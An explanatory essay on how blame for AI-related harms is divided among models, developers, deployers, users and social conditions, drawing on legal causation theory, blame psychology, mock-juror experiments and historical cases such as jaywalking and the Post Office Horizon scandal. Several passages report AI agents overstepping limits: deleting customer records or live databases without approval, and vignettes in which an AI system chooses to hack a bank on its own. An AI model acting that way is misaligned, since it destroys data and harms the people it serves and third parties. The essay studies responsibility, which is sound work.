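# Interested parties and the attribution of blame for AI-related harms

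## What does it mean to blame the model, the user or social conditions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, screen job applicants, match faces for the police and run commands on company servers. When this sometimes ends in a death, a crash, a false arrest or a lost job, people usually disagree about who or what to blame. Some blame the model (the trained software that produced the output). Others blame the developer (the organisation that built, trained or supplied the system), the deployer (the organisation or person that put it to work where the harm occurred) or the user (the person who operated it or conversed with it). Still others blame social conditions (causes outside both the product and the user), such as understaffing, poverty, poor health care and weak regulation.

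An attribution is a statement about who or what caused a harm or is responsible for it. Many people who make attributions are interested parties, meaning that they stand to gain or lose money, power, reputation or legal protection depending on who gets the blame. For example, a company facing a lawsuit has a reason to find that its customer misused the product, and the customer's lawyer has a reason to find a defect. How much these interests shape attributions is an empirical question, but the word "responsible" covers several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

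### Four claims about one accident

In an invented case, an employee of a small mail-order firm tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to clear out some old test accounts. The agent misreads the instruction and deletes all the firm's customer records. The vendor had shipped the agent with permission to delete anything in the database. The firm's rules required a colleague to approve any deletion, but the employee was in a hurry and skipped that step. A year earlier the managers had cut the nightly backups to save money, so nobody can restore the records.

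In April 2026, a coding agent reportedly used an access token with broad powers to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms, lists the case as *Incident 1469* and names PocketOS as both a deployer and a harmed party.

Asking who was responsible for the mail-order firm's loss can mean asking what caused it or who deserves moral blame. The agent's misreading was plainly one of the causes. Moral blame depends on what people knew and what they could reasonably have done. The employee knew the rule, but deserves less blame if the managers had set deadlines that nobody could meet while following it. It is doubtful whether software can deserve moral blame at all.

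Legal liability, a duty to pay or suffer punishment, is different again. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit, and owners are liable for harm done by their dangerous dogs, while a person who causes harm owes nothing if they did nothing the law treats as a ground of liability. Honoré adds that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. A legal claim over harm caused by a model therefore has to be made against somebody who made or used it.

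Last, one might be asking who is best placed to prevent a repeat. The vendor could turn off the product's ability to delete for all its customers at once, even if its settings were no worse than any competitor's. Some legal theorists, including Richard Posner, would hold whoever could have avoided a loss most cheaply liable for it in civil law. That is a proposal about where the law should place costs, and it does not show that the liable party behaved badly. Someone who could have prevented a loss is not necessarily to blame for it. Similarly, the fact that the employee broke a rule does not rule out the product as a cause of the loss.

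### Necessary conditions and "the cause"

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act or condition. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, places this test at the core of most legal inquiries into causation. The court then asks whether some intervening event cancels the defendant's liability. In the case of the lost customer records, four conditions meet the but-for test, because changing any one of them would have saved the records. If the agent had read the instruction correctly, it would have removed a few test accounts. With narrower permissions, it would have produced an error message. A colleague who saw the request would, let us suppose, have refused it. With a backup from the night before, the firm would have lost only an afternoon's work.

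So each condition accounts for 100% of the loss, because none of the loss would have occurred if any one of them had been absent. The four percentages add up to 400, which is possible because but-for causes, unlike shares of a bill, do not divide a single sum. A larger causal role for the employee therefore does not leave a smaller one for the vendor, though people regularly argue as if it did.

The list of causes depends on how one describes the harm. The missing backups are a cause of the permanent loss of the records but not of their deletion, since the agent would have deleted the records with or without backups. The managers will therefore prefer to describe the harm as the deletion, while the vendor will prefer to describe it as the loss.

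The test is also known to fail when each of two events would have been enough to cause the harm. Honoré gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so under the test neither shot seems to be a cause. Several theorists prefer to call a condition a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm, and each shot meets that definition. The mail-order firm's case would raise the same difficulty if a disk had failed in the same minute as the agent's mistake.

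Nobody lists all the but-for causes of an event. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, cites a story of a fatal car accident that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. People choose one or two causes and call them "the cause", a habit known as causal selection. John Stuart Mill thought this habit indefensible. He wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them".

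H.L.A. Hart and Honoré took the habit more seriously in their book on causation in the law, first published in 1959. On Summers's account, they found that people pick out two kinds of causes: departures from the normal course of events, and free, deliberate human acts. A short circuit or a dropped cigarette counts as the cause of a fire, but the oxygen in the air does not, though no fire would burn without it. In a laboratory that takes special care to exclude oxygen, the oxygen becomes the cause. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton, a critic of the theory, calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan", and she and others hold that questions of legal policy decide such cases. Summers concedes that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of English usage but argues that later experiments support both principles, with refinements.

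*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes one such experiment, in which a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor have each taken one. Only the assistant had permission. On a seven-point scale, subjects rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 5.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant 2.8, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either had not taken one. Hitchcock and Knobe think this way of selecting causes is useful because it directs attention to the thing most worth changing. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward largely agrees that selection follows regular patterns and often serves a purpose, but adds that people also select causes in ways that do not serve it.

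Nobody in the mail-order firm meant to destroy anything, so the principle about deliberate acts has no work to do there. Everything hangs on what counts as abnormal, and "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. This is where interests find room. Woodward sets out a measure that Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017 to predict people's ratings of causes. Where an outcome needs several conditions together, the score of each condition is

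(1 − p) + p × q

where p is how often the condition occurs and q is the chance that all the others are present. The rarer the condition, the higher its score. Suppose that agents misread such an instruction once in 100 times, that employees skip the approval once in ten, that half of small firms lack working backups, that nine vendors in ten ship broad permissions, and that these four things are independent. The misreading then scores 0.99, the skipped approval 0.90, the missing backups 0.50 and the broad permissions 0.10. (The scores sum to about 2.5, so they are not shares either.)

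If the employee shows that staff at such firms skip the approval nine times in ten because the request pops up all day long, the score for skipping it falls from 0.90 to about 0.10, although nothing about the accident has changed. Both sides will be telling the truth when the vendor cites the written rule and the employee cites the usual practice.

*MoCa* (2023), which compares causal judgments by people and language models, lists other habits that psychologists have found in how people select causes: they favour actions over omissions, later events over earlier ones, and malfunctioning machines over machines that work as they should. All of these habits favour naming the agent as the cause. The year-old decision about backups will probably go unmentioned or be treated as a background condition, like understaffing or tight budgets, even though particular managers made it. Talk of "conditions"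 is sometimes accurate, but it can also leave those managers out.

### What each party would like to hear

Most parties to such a dispute have an interest in which condition is called the cause. The table lists the main parties and the answer that would suit each in the case of the deleted records.

| Party | What it stands to gain or lose | Answer that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sales, reputation, damages, new regulation | The employee skipped the approval; the firm kept no backups |
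| Deployers | Customers' trust, damages, the managers' own jobs | The agent was defective, or the employee broke the rules |
| Users | Job, good name, sometimes prosecution | The agent misread a clear instruction; everyone skips that step |
| Victims, here customers with lost orders | Compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong | Whatever reaches someone able to pay |
| Critics and plaintiffs' lawyers | Influence and funding for critics; fees for lawyers | The vendor chose dangerous settings |
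| Journalists | Readers, standing, access to sources | An AI agent wiped out a company |
| Governments | Public confidence, investment, powers to regulate | Human error, if they are courting the industry; unsafe products, if they want new powers |

These are tendencies, and a party can have conflicting interests. For example, a developer that blames its customers too readily will lose customers, and a deployer that blames the agent has to explain why it bought the agent.

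Even if causes do not compete for shares, the parties fight as though they did, partly because a payment by one defendant can spare another. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) suggests a further reason. It argues that talk of irresponsible users shields companies and governments, because public attention is limited and stories about individuals crowd out stories about institutions. The paper does not excuse users altogether, and it holds that lawyers who cited AI-generated falsehoods in court deserved their penalties. Its evidence for crowding out comes from studies of climate debates, so applying the claim to AI remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

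### Motivated attribution

A motivated attribution is one that follows the speaker's interest more closely than it follows the evidence. This is easy to define and hard to detect, because outsiders can see the statement and the interest but seldom the reasoning in between. Four tests help:

1. The speaker's standard of evidence changes with the stakes. The vendor accepts a single chat message as proof that the employee skipped the approval, then demands a full forensic report before it will concede that the agent misread anything.
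2. The speaker reverses position when roles reverse. The same vendor loses data to a tool it bought from another supplier, and now holds that suppliers must answer for unsafe default settings.
3. Private records contradict public statements. The vendor's engineers had warned one another about the broad permissions months before its spokesman called them safe.
4. An independent inquiry finds otherwise. Investigators with access to the logs, and no stake in the result, reject the vendor's account.

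An honest speaker can fail any of these tests. It is sensible to ask for more evidence before reaching a conclusion that would lead to something expensive, such as a recall, so a double standard is suspicious only where the two conclusions would have similar consequences. A speaker who reverses position between two accidents may be responding to a real difference between them. Honest people also make mistakes, and a finding against a speaker suggests a motive mainly when the speaker's errors repeatedly favour their own financial interests. Investigators may also have interests of their own.

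Private records seem to be the best evidence of the four, but they also need careful reading. Fortune (2026) reported on internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, about a series of outages. The documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but according to CNBC somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that even that one was caused by a user error unrelated to AI, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. The deletion is what one would expect whether somebody was burying an awkward finding or correcting a mistaken draft.

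Amazon blamed user error for another outage, in December 2025, which followed its cloud engineers' decision to let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises the Financial Times's reporting, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said the user error was misconfigured access controls and that the same issue could occur with any developer tool. If so, accidents of this type do not require AI, but this one might still not have happened without it. The access controls and the agent's decision may both have been but-for causes.

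A claim can be true even if the speaker has an interest in making it. The vendor has an interest in saying that its agent was free of defects, and the plaintiff's lawyer has an interest in saying that it was not. If interest made a claim false, both claims would be false, which is impossible. Interested parties also tend to hold the best evidence, since the vendor has the logs and the employee knows what was on the screen. An interest does justify looking more closely at a claim, particularly at what the speaker leaves out. It is true that the employee skipped the approval and that this mistake caused the loss, but it does not follow that the product did not also cause it.

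Motivated attribution can also be sincere. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) cites an experiment by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that people with different moral views on abortion differ over how abnormal it is to take insufficient care of a fetus, and that this can lead them to name different causes of a miscarriage, even though they have no damages to avoid. The psychologist Mark Alicke has proposed that an immediate dislike of what someone did biases people towards whatever causal account will support blaming that person. Hitchcock and Knobe dispute this as a general explanation of causal selection, but sincere bias could arise in a company whichever view is right. An engineer who has spent years on a product and answered hundreds of complaints from careless customers will look for user error first. There is nearly always some to find, and the engineer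 may stop looking after finding it.

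## How do people divide blame when an AI system is one of several causes?

An engineer who stops looking after finding a user's mistake still has to convince outsiders, such as customers, reporters or a jury, that the user is to blame. Psychologists who study how outsiders assign blame disagree about whether people work out the causes before blaming somebody, or first want to blame somebody and then judge the causes to fit.

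### Two theories of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) argues that people arrive at blame through a series of questions, which it calls the Path Model of Blame. People notice an event that breaks a norm and ask whether anyone caused it. If nobody did, they may feel angry or sad, but they have no one to blame. If somebody did, they ask whether that person acted on purpose. If so, they consider the person's reasons, so killing in self-defence earns little blame. If not, they ask whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have (capacity, which covers both foreseeing the harm and being able to stop it). They blame the person for an accident only if both answers are yes.

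In the invented case of the mail-order firm, the written rule obliged the employee to get the approval they skipped. The employee could dispute that obligation by saying everyone skips that step, or dispute their capacity to meet it by citing impossible deadlines. The vendor could clearly have shipped its agent with narrower permissions, so its lawyers would argue about whether it was obliged to. The agent itself fits the model badly, because Malle and colleagues hold that only something able to understand norms and adjust its conduct to them is open to blame.

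Their main evidence is the order in which people look for information. When participants read about a bad event and could ask anything, they mostly asked who caused it. Once they knew that, they asked whether the act was deliberate, and once they knew it was, they asked for reasons. The order held even when they had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. The pattern was less tidy for accidents, where participants mixed questions about prevention with questions about background details and other people's involvement. The evidence on obligation is also thin, since most experiments use stories in which the obligation is not in doubt.

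Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, offers a rival theory, the culpable control model. It starts from similar factors: whether people chose their actions freely, how much those actions contributed to the harm, and whether they wanted or foresaw the result. But it also gives a central role to observers' immediate dislike, which Alicke thinks biases them. This reaction is only half conscious and can come from things that are not evidence, such as reputation or social group. An observer who reacts badly to someone engages in what Alicke calls blame validation, which means exaggerating that person's control over events, accepting weaker evidence against them, or looking for more evidence against them.

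Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, tested the idea on 174 students, who read about a driver called John who hit another car while doing about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone. Half the students read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included a second cause: spilled oil, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign. When the students had to complete a sentence naming the primary cause, 43 of 87 named John if he was hiding the present, and 69 of 87 named him if he was hiding the cocaine.

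The story fixed John's speed, which weakens one possible defense of the Path Model: that the motive is relevant evidence because someone who keeps cocaine at home is probably a more reckless driver. The size of the effect is a better reason for caution. When the same students rated how far John was a cause on a scale from 0 to 10, the averages were 5.7 with the present and 6.5 with the cocaine. So a modest difference in ratings becomes a large majority when people have to name one cause, as headline writers usually do.

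The two theories are partly compatible, and Malle and colleagues accept that motives can distort the answers to their questions. But the theories imply different strategies for an interested party. If the Path Model is right, a company that wants to blame a user should show that the user had a duty and could easily have taken a precaution. If Alicke is right, it would also help to show that the user was unpleasant.

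### Jurors who blame the machine

American courts do not let jurors assign fault to software, so real verdicts cannot show whether jurors would like to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, put the question to 199 Americans, recruited online, who acted as jurors in invented lawsuits. Each judged two of four accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000:

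- A fan clones an influencer's voice and posts the recordings on a forum. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped. The police cannot tell whether an AI tool or ordinary software made that recording.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI-written diet that a friend gave him, along with the friend's own advice to fast, and ignores the diet's warning to see a doctor. The fasting puts him in hospital.
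- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot whose maker trains on uploads by default. Strangers extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website on a server shared with a neighbour's shop. It deletes the shop's records without asking. The neighbour, who ran the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

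The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, which adds carelessness and foreseeability to the but-for test. In the first phase, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had built and deployed it. In the second phase, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and divided the fault once more, with a calculator showing what each party would pay.

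Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check on both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants did so in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted records, where the product had helped to cause the harm, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. Their reasons differed in ways that matter to the company. One participant put 65% of the fault for the deleted records on the AI system because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no separate reason to blame the company. Another reasoned that the system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

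When the AI system was no longer among the parties to blame, its share of the blame had to go to the others. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for any part of that share that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Among answers that had blamed the AI system, they found leakage in 73% by one measure and 27% by another. Three jurors who began with identical answers about the novel illustrate why the two figures differ so much.

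| Percentage of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second phase | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave all 15 points to the company, so nothing leaked. Juror B kept the three parties in the same proportions as before and scaled them up to fill the gap. If the AI system's share was *a*, a party that began with a share *s* ends up with

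100 × *s* / (100 − *a*)

which for the company is 100 × 40 / 85, or about 47. The absolute measure compares everyone with juror A, and by that standard juror B leaked eight points, two to the victim and six to the user. The proportional measure compares everyone with juror B, who by definition leaked nothing. Juror C leaked by either standard: 25 points on the absolute measure and 17 on the proportional one. C even cut the company's share to below its starting point. If a victim's compensation falls in line with their own fault, the most this author could recover is $90,000 from juror A, $88,000 from B and $75,000 from C.

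On the absolute measure, 71 of 97 answers (73%) leaked. On the proportional measure, 26 of 95 did (27%), leaving out two answers that put all the fault on the AI system and so left nothing to scale up. Most of the difference comes from people who answered like juror B or somewhere between jurors A and B. Whether they shifted blame onto the wrong party depends on what the company owes for its product. The absolute measure treats the company like the AI system's employer, while the proportional measure follows the way American courts usually divide what a bankrupt defendant cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to the view that the company should absorb everything. Lawyers for a plaintiff and for the company could fairly quote the 73% and the 27%, respectively.

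Even the lower figure may not apply to other accidents. In all four stories the victim could have prevented the harm, so participants could always blame the victim. A man whom the police arrest because of a false face match has usually done nothing to blame him for. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system as an option both times, so some of the shift may just be people changing their minds.

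The third phase comes closest to a test of motivated attribution. Some American rules have thresholds at which a small change in a party's share of fault sharply changes what is paid. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, a defendant with 1% may have to pay everything the victim is owed. Two other rules set the threshold at about half the fault. Jurors who wanted the victim to be paid could therefore adjust their findings to cross a threshold, but few did. Under these rules, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only rules without thresholds. The pooled shift across all four rules was 3.9 percentage points towards the victim (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), and no single rule had a clear effect.

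None of the jurors who moved a fault percentage across the cutoff for compensation mentioned the money in their explanations. One had given the novelist 20% of the fault, then cut it to zero after learning that any fault would cancel his compensation. The juror explained that, on reflection, the novelist could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Another cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his claim, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. This looks like blame validation in reverse, in which a wish to compensate someone shapes a finding about what he could foresee, but the evidence comes from only a handful of people.

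The experiment also partially tests the Path Model. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties who had both accidentally contributed to the harm. The party with more of the two blame factors, obligation and capacity, received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of cases, compared with 58% expected by chance. When two parties had the same factors, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% expected by chance. Obligation and capacity therefore predict fairly well which party gets more blame, but are poor predictors of how much each gets.

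### What happens when a developer enters the story

Jurors who divide 100% of the blame can give more to one party only by giving less to another. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) avoided this by having people in Britain and the United States rate each party separately from 0 to 100. Every story described the hacking of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, usually by an AI system that a man called Henry Brown had been using. The stories varied in how much Brown had asked for. In some versions he ordered the hack, which is misuse. In others he asked the system only to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, which researchers would call misalignment because it pursued the task in a way its user had not intended. The table gives average ratings of blame.

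| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money; system picks the means | 50 | 74 | – |
| System picks both the goal and the means | 49 | 73 | – |
| User orders the hack; developer ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money; developer skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The largest differences in blame come from what Brown asked for. When he had not ordered a crime, it hardly mattered whether the system chose only the means or also the goal. In the third story, he had only told the system about his political ambitions, and people still gave him a blame score of 49.

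Another experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI system told Brown to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for the AI system when it had made the same choice.

In the story of the innocent request, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36 when a developer was added. There was no such drop when the user had ordered the crime. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces the user's blame but not the AI system's. Their figures support this only weakly. The 50 and the 36 come from separate groups of people, who read stories that differed in other ways. In the version without a developer, the user, Brown, wanted the money for a political campaign. The version with a developer left out the campaign and said that Brown had left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Their first experiment used neither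 detail, and his blame there was 45. Compared with that rating, the drop is about nine points, which samples of 50 and 78 people could easily produce by chance. The AI system's rating also fell a little, from 74 to 68, and the statistical test did not show that adding a developer affected the two ratings differently.

Splitting the AI system into two components had a bigger effect, even though it added no one new to the story. In another experiment, the innocent-request story described the system as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. People rated the user's blame at 28, well below either 45 or 50, and the components' blame at 70 and 79. They seem to treat blame as a fixed sum, although they were free to raise one rating without lowering another. If the result holds up, a user's lawyer has good reason to describe the system's components in detail, and a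 company's lawyer has good reason to focus almost entirely on the user.

When the user gave a criminal order instead of making an innocent request, the user's blame rose from 36 to 88, but the developer's fell only from 82 to 78, a difference that could be due to chance. This should worry companies that plan to argue misuse. However, both versions described a careless developer that had skipped proper tests or ignored their results. A developer that had tested its system thoroughly might well have been blamed less.

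### Why earlier studies disagree

Research on blaming machines began well before these experiments, and its results conflict. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. A year later Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations they tested. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether people are dividing blame between two drivers in one accident or judging a single driver, who may be human or automated. In some of Carro and Lagnado's stories, people blamed the AI system more than the user, and in others they blamed it less.

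People also differ in whether they think blaming a machine makes sense. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found, in three studies with 1,153 participants, that those who considered AI systems suitable targets of blame blamed them as much as they blamed the humans involved, while the others mostly did not blame the systems. The average blame assigned to a system therefore depends heavily on the mix of these two groups in the sample. Unfair or harmful decisions raised blame for designers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the system. Simple explanations of the decision did not change blame for any party, except that openly discriminatory explanations raised blame for developers and users.

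The evidence on whether perceiving a mind in an AI system affects blame is mixed because of how one study was designed. According to Carro and Lagnado, Minjoo Joo found in 2024 that people who perceive a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link, with correlations of 0.12 for perceived planning and self-control and 0.11 for perceived pain and pleasure, neither clearly different from zero. But they asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, which may not resemble the one that deleted the shop's records. Two thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with blame.

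### From vignettes to real disputes

Neither of the two 2026 studies gave participants a stake in which party was blamed. Carro and Lagnado paid a flat fee of under a pound. Nguyen and colleagues paid $10, plus a dollar for each explanation that ranked among the most persuasive, whichever party it favoured. *A dual-motive model of scapegoating* (2012) is more relevant because it reports experiments, unrelated to AI, on people who shift blame to relieve their own guilt or regain a sense of control. However, those personal stakes are very different from those of a company facing damages. The AI experiments therefore help to predict which arguments would persuade a jury, but they do not show how much having a stake biases the judgment of the person making the argument.

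The most useful facts for someone trying to steer that audience are what the user asked for, who had been warned, and what precautions were available. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for the same freak accident when their attention had been drawn to the seat belts he could have used. A company that publishes a long list of safety tips after a death may be giving good advice, but it also draws attention to precautions the user could have taken.

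Real disputes differ from these stories mainly because someone has to establish the facts. Carro and Lagnado's stories open with the words "Investigations confirmed". Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors a one-line finding on each party's duty and ability to prevent the harm, and in later rounds reminded them of their earlier answers. In court, the two sides would spend weeks disputing those findings, and the company would hold most of the records. The mock jurors also judged alone, without lawyers or fellow jurors, and all had university degrees.

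Such differences could push the results either way. Deliberation might expose a juror who lowers a victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49% without giving a reason, or a sympathetic jury might agree to make the same change. Valerie Hans, whose research on civil juries Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued, attitudes that jurors have before they hear any witnesses.

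## When have users been blamed for faults in a technology?

In three well-documented cases, people who used a technology, or merely got in its way, took the blame for dangers its makers could have reduced. The first is the shift of blame from motorists to pedestrians in the United States in the 1920s. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juryman wanted the car's owner to pay, whoever had caused the accident. By 1930 Americans had a common word, "jaywalker", for a pedestrian who had only himself to blame. The other cases are the British Post Office's prosecution of its branch managers over faulty accounts, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

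### Road deaths in the United States

In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton (2007) traces the reversal to a campaign by carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs, who called themselves "motordom". Before the campaign, custom and law gave everyone a right to the street, including children at play. Most people held that a driver who went faster than a horse was solely responsible for the consequences, and police and judges largely agreed. Norton writes that even the intended use of a car was a misuse of the street. His *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes a New York magistrate, Bruce Cobb, who held drivers responsible even for the safety of a pedestrian who darted across a crowded road.

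In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one. Norton thinks this scare did more than anything else to persuade the industry that it had to change people's minds about what streets were for.

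A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. City safety campaigns spread the insult with help from car interests. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed cards to offenders, and in New York a clown let a slow Model T hit him again and again. In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft new rules with fines for jaywalkers. The rules took effect in January 1925 and became a model for other cities. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them. This also kept the rules out of court, where judges might have struck them down.

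The industry also began to compile its own accident figures. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, supplied newspapers with blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent back its own conclusions about who was at fault. George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924 Cobb was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected "a smoke screen". That Graham announced his conclusion before he had the data is strong evidence of motivated attribution. He could still have been right about many accidents, and juries that made the owner pay regardless of fault had been unfair to careful drivers.

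Carmakers gained most, since they could go on selling speed. Over the next four decades they had a similar interest in blaming bad driving. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history published by the federal highway agency, describes an industry that supported better roads and more skilful drivers while making its cars bigger and faster, and it had a commercial reason to do so. Ford had advertised a car on its safety features in 1956, the model sold badly, and the industry stopped using safety to sell cars.

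Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked this emphasis on "the nut behind the wheel". Nader told a Senate committee that people would always look out of the window or drive drunk, and that a car should still protect them and anyone they hit. He also cited government research that had found that most accidents involved average, normally responsible drivers working near the limit of their ability.

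General Motors, whose Corvair was the book's chief example, hired a lawyer who hired private detectives to investigate Nader. When the press found out, the company called this a "routine investigation" into whether he was working for people suing over the Corvair. Nader sued, and the case revealed a recording of the lawyer telling the chief detective that the company wanted "to shut him up". General Motors settled for $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing. Congress had already passed two safety laws in 1966, with almost no votes against. They led to federal standards for vehicle design and the creation of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

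Nader was less successful on the Corvair itself. NHTSA tested the 1960–63 models at his request and concluded in 1972 that they were no more likely than comparable cars to roll over or go out of control. The book's most famous accusation was at best exaggerated, though his argument that cars should protect people in a crash did not depend on it.

The death rates also reflect less well on the reformers than people often suppose. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

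| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The rate fell by about 3% a year between 1923 and 1966, when safety policy concentrated on roads and road users, and by about 2.6% a year between 1966 and 2024. The long decline therefore does not by itself show that vehicle design was the neglected cause, although the rate had been rising for several years before the 1966 laws. Weingroff cites a more direct estimate by NHTSA that government-mandated changes, mainly in vehicle design, saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. NHTSA writes many of those mandates and has an interest in a high estimate, but even half that number would be an enormous effect.

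Driver behaviour still matters a great deal. In NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, drunk driving accounts for 11,904 deaths, or 30% of road deaths, and speeding for 29%. Among people killed in cars and light trucks whose seat belt use was known, 48% were not wearing one. (These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together to give a total for driver error.) Among pedestrians killed who were aged 14 and over, 27% were over the drivers' alcohol limit.

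A much larger figure, 94%, comes from a 2015 NHTSA fact sheet. It is the proportion of sampled crashes in which investigators assigned the "critical reason" to the driver. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and is often the last failure in the chain of events. The fact sheet states that it is neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault. People quoted the 94% for years without that caveat, until the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, objected. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, NHTSA then promised to reword its website. A method that looks for the last failure will usually identify the driver, because the engineers finished their work years before the crash.

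Nearly 1.4 million people died on American roads in the roughly 40 years between the jaywalking campaign and the 1966 laws. Padded dashboards and seat belts needed no scientific breakthrough, so safer cars would probably have saved many of them, though nobody can say how many.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed contractors, soon reported shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as carelessness or theft. It demanded that sub-postmasters make up the money and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports about 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015.

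One of Horizon's bugs was named after Dalmellington, a Scottish branch. Staff recorded a delivery of cash, the screen failed to clear, and each further press of the enter key recorded the delivery again. In 2015 a clerk received £8,000 but the system recorded £32,000, creating an apparent shortfall of £24,000. No money was missing, but the clerk's only evidence was the cash in the drawer, which appeared to confirm the shortfall.

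Blaming its sub-postmasters let the Post Office collect money from them, avoid questions about every other account Horizon had produced, and protect a costly project on which the whole network depended. Fujitsu kept a valuable contract. The Post Office could also bring private prosecutions, as any company in England and Wales can, so in most of these cases it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Other prosecutors relied on its help. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that a government department, with Post Office support, brought roughly 100 further prosecutions for benefit fraud.

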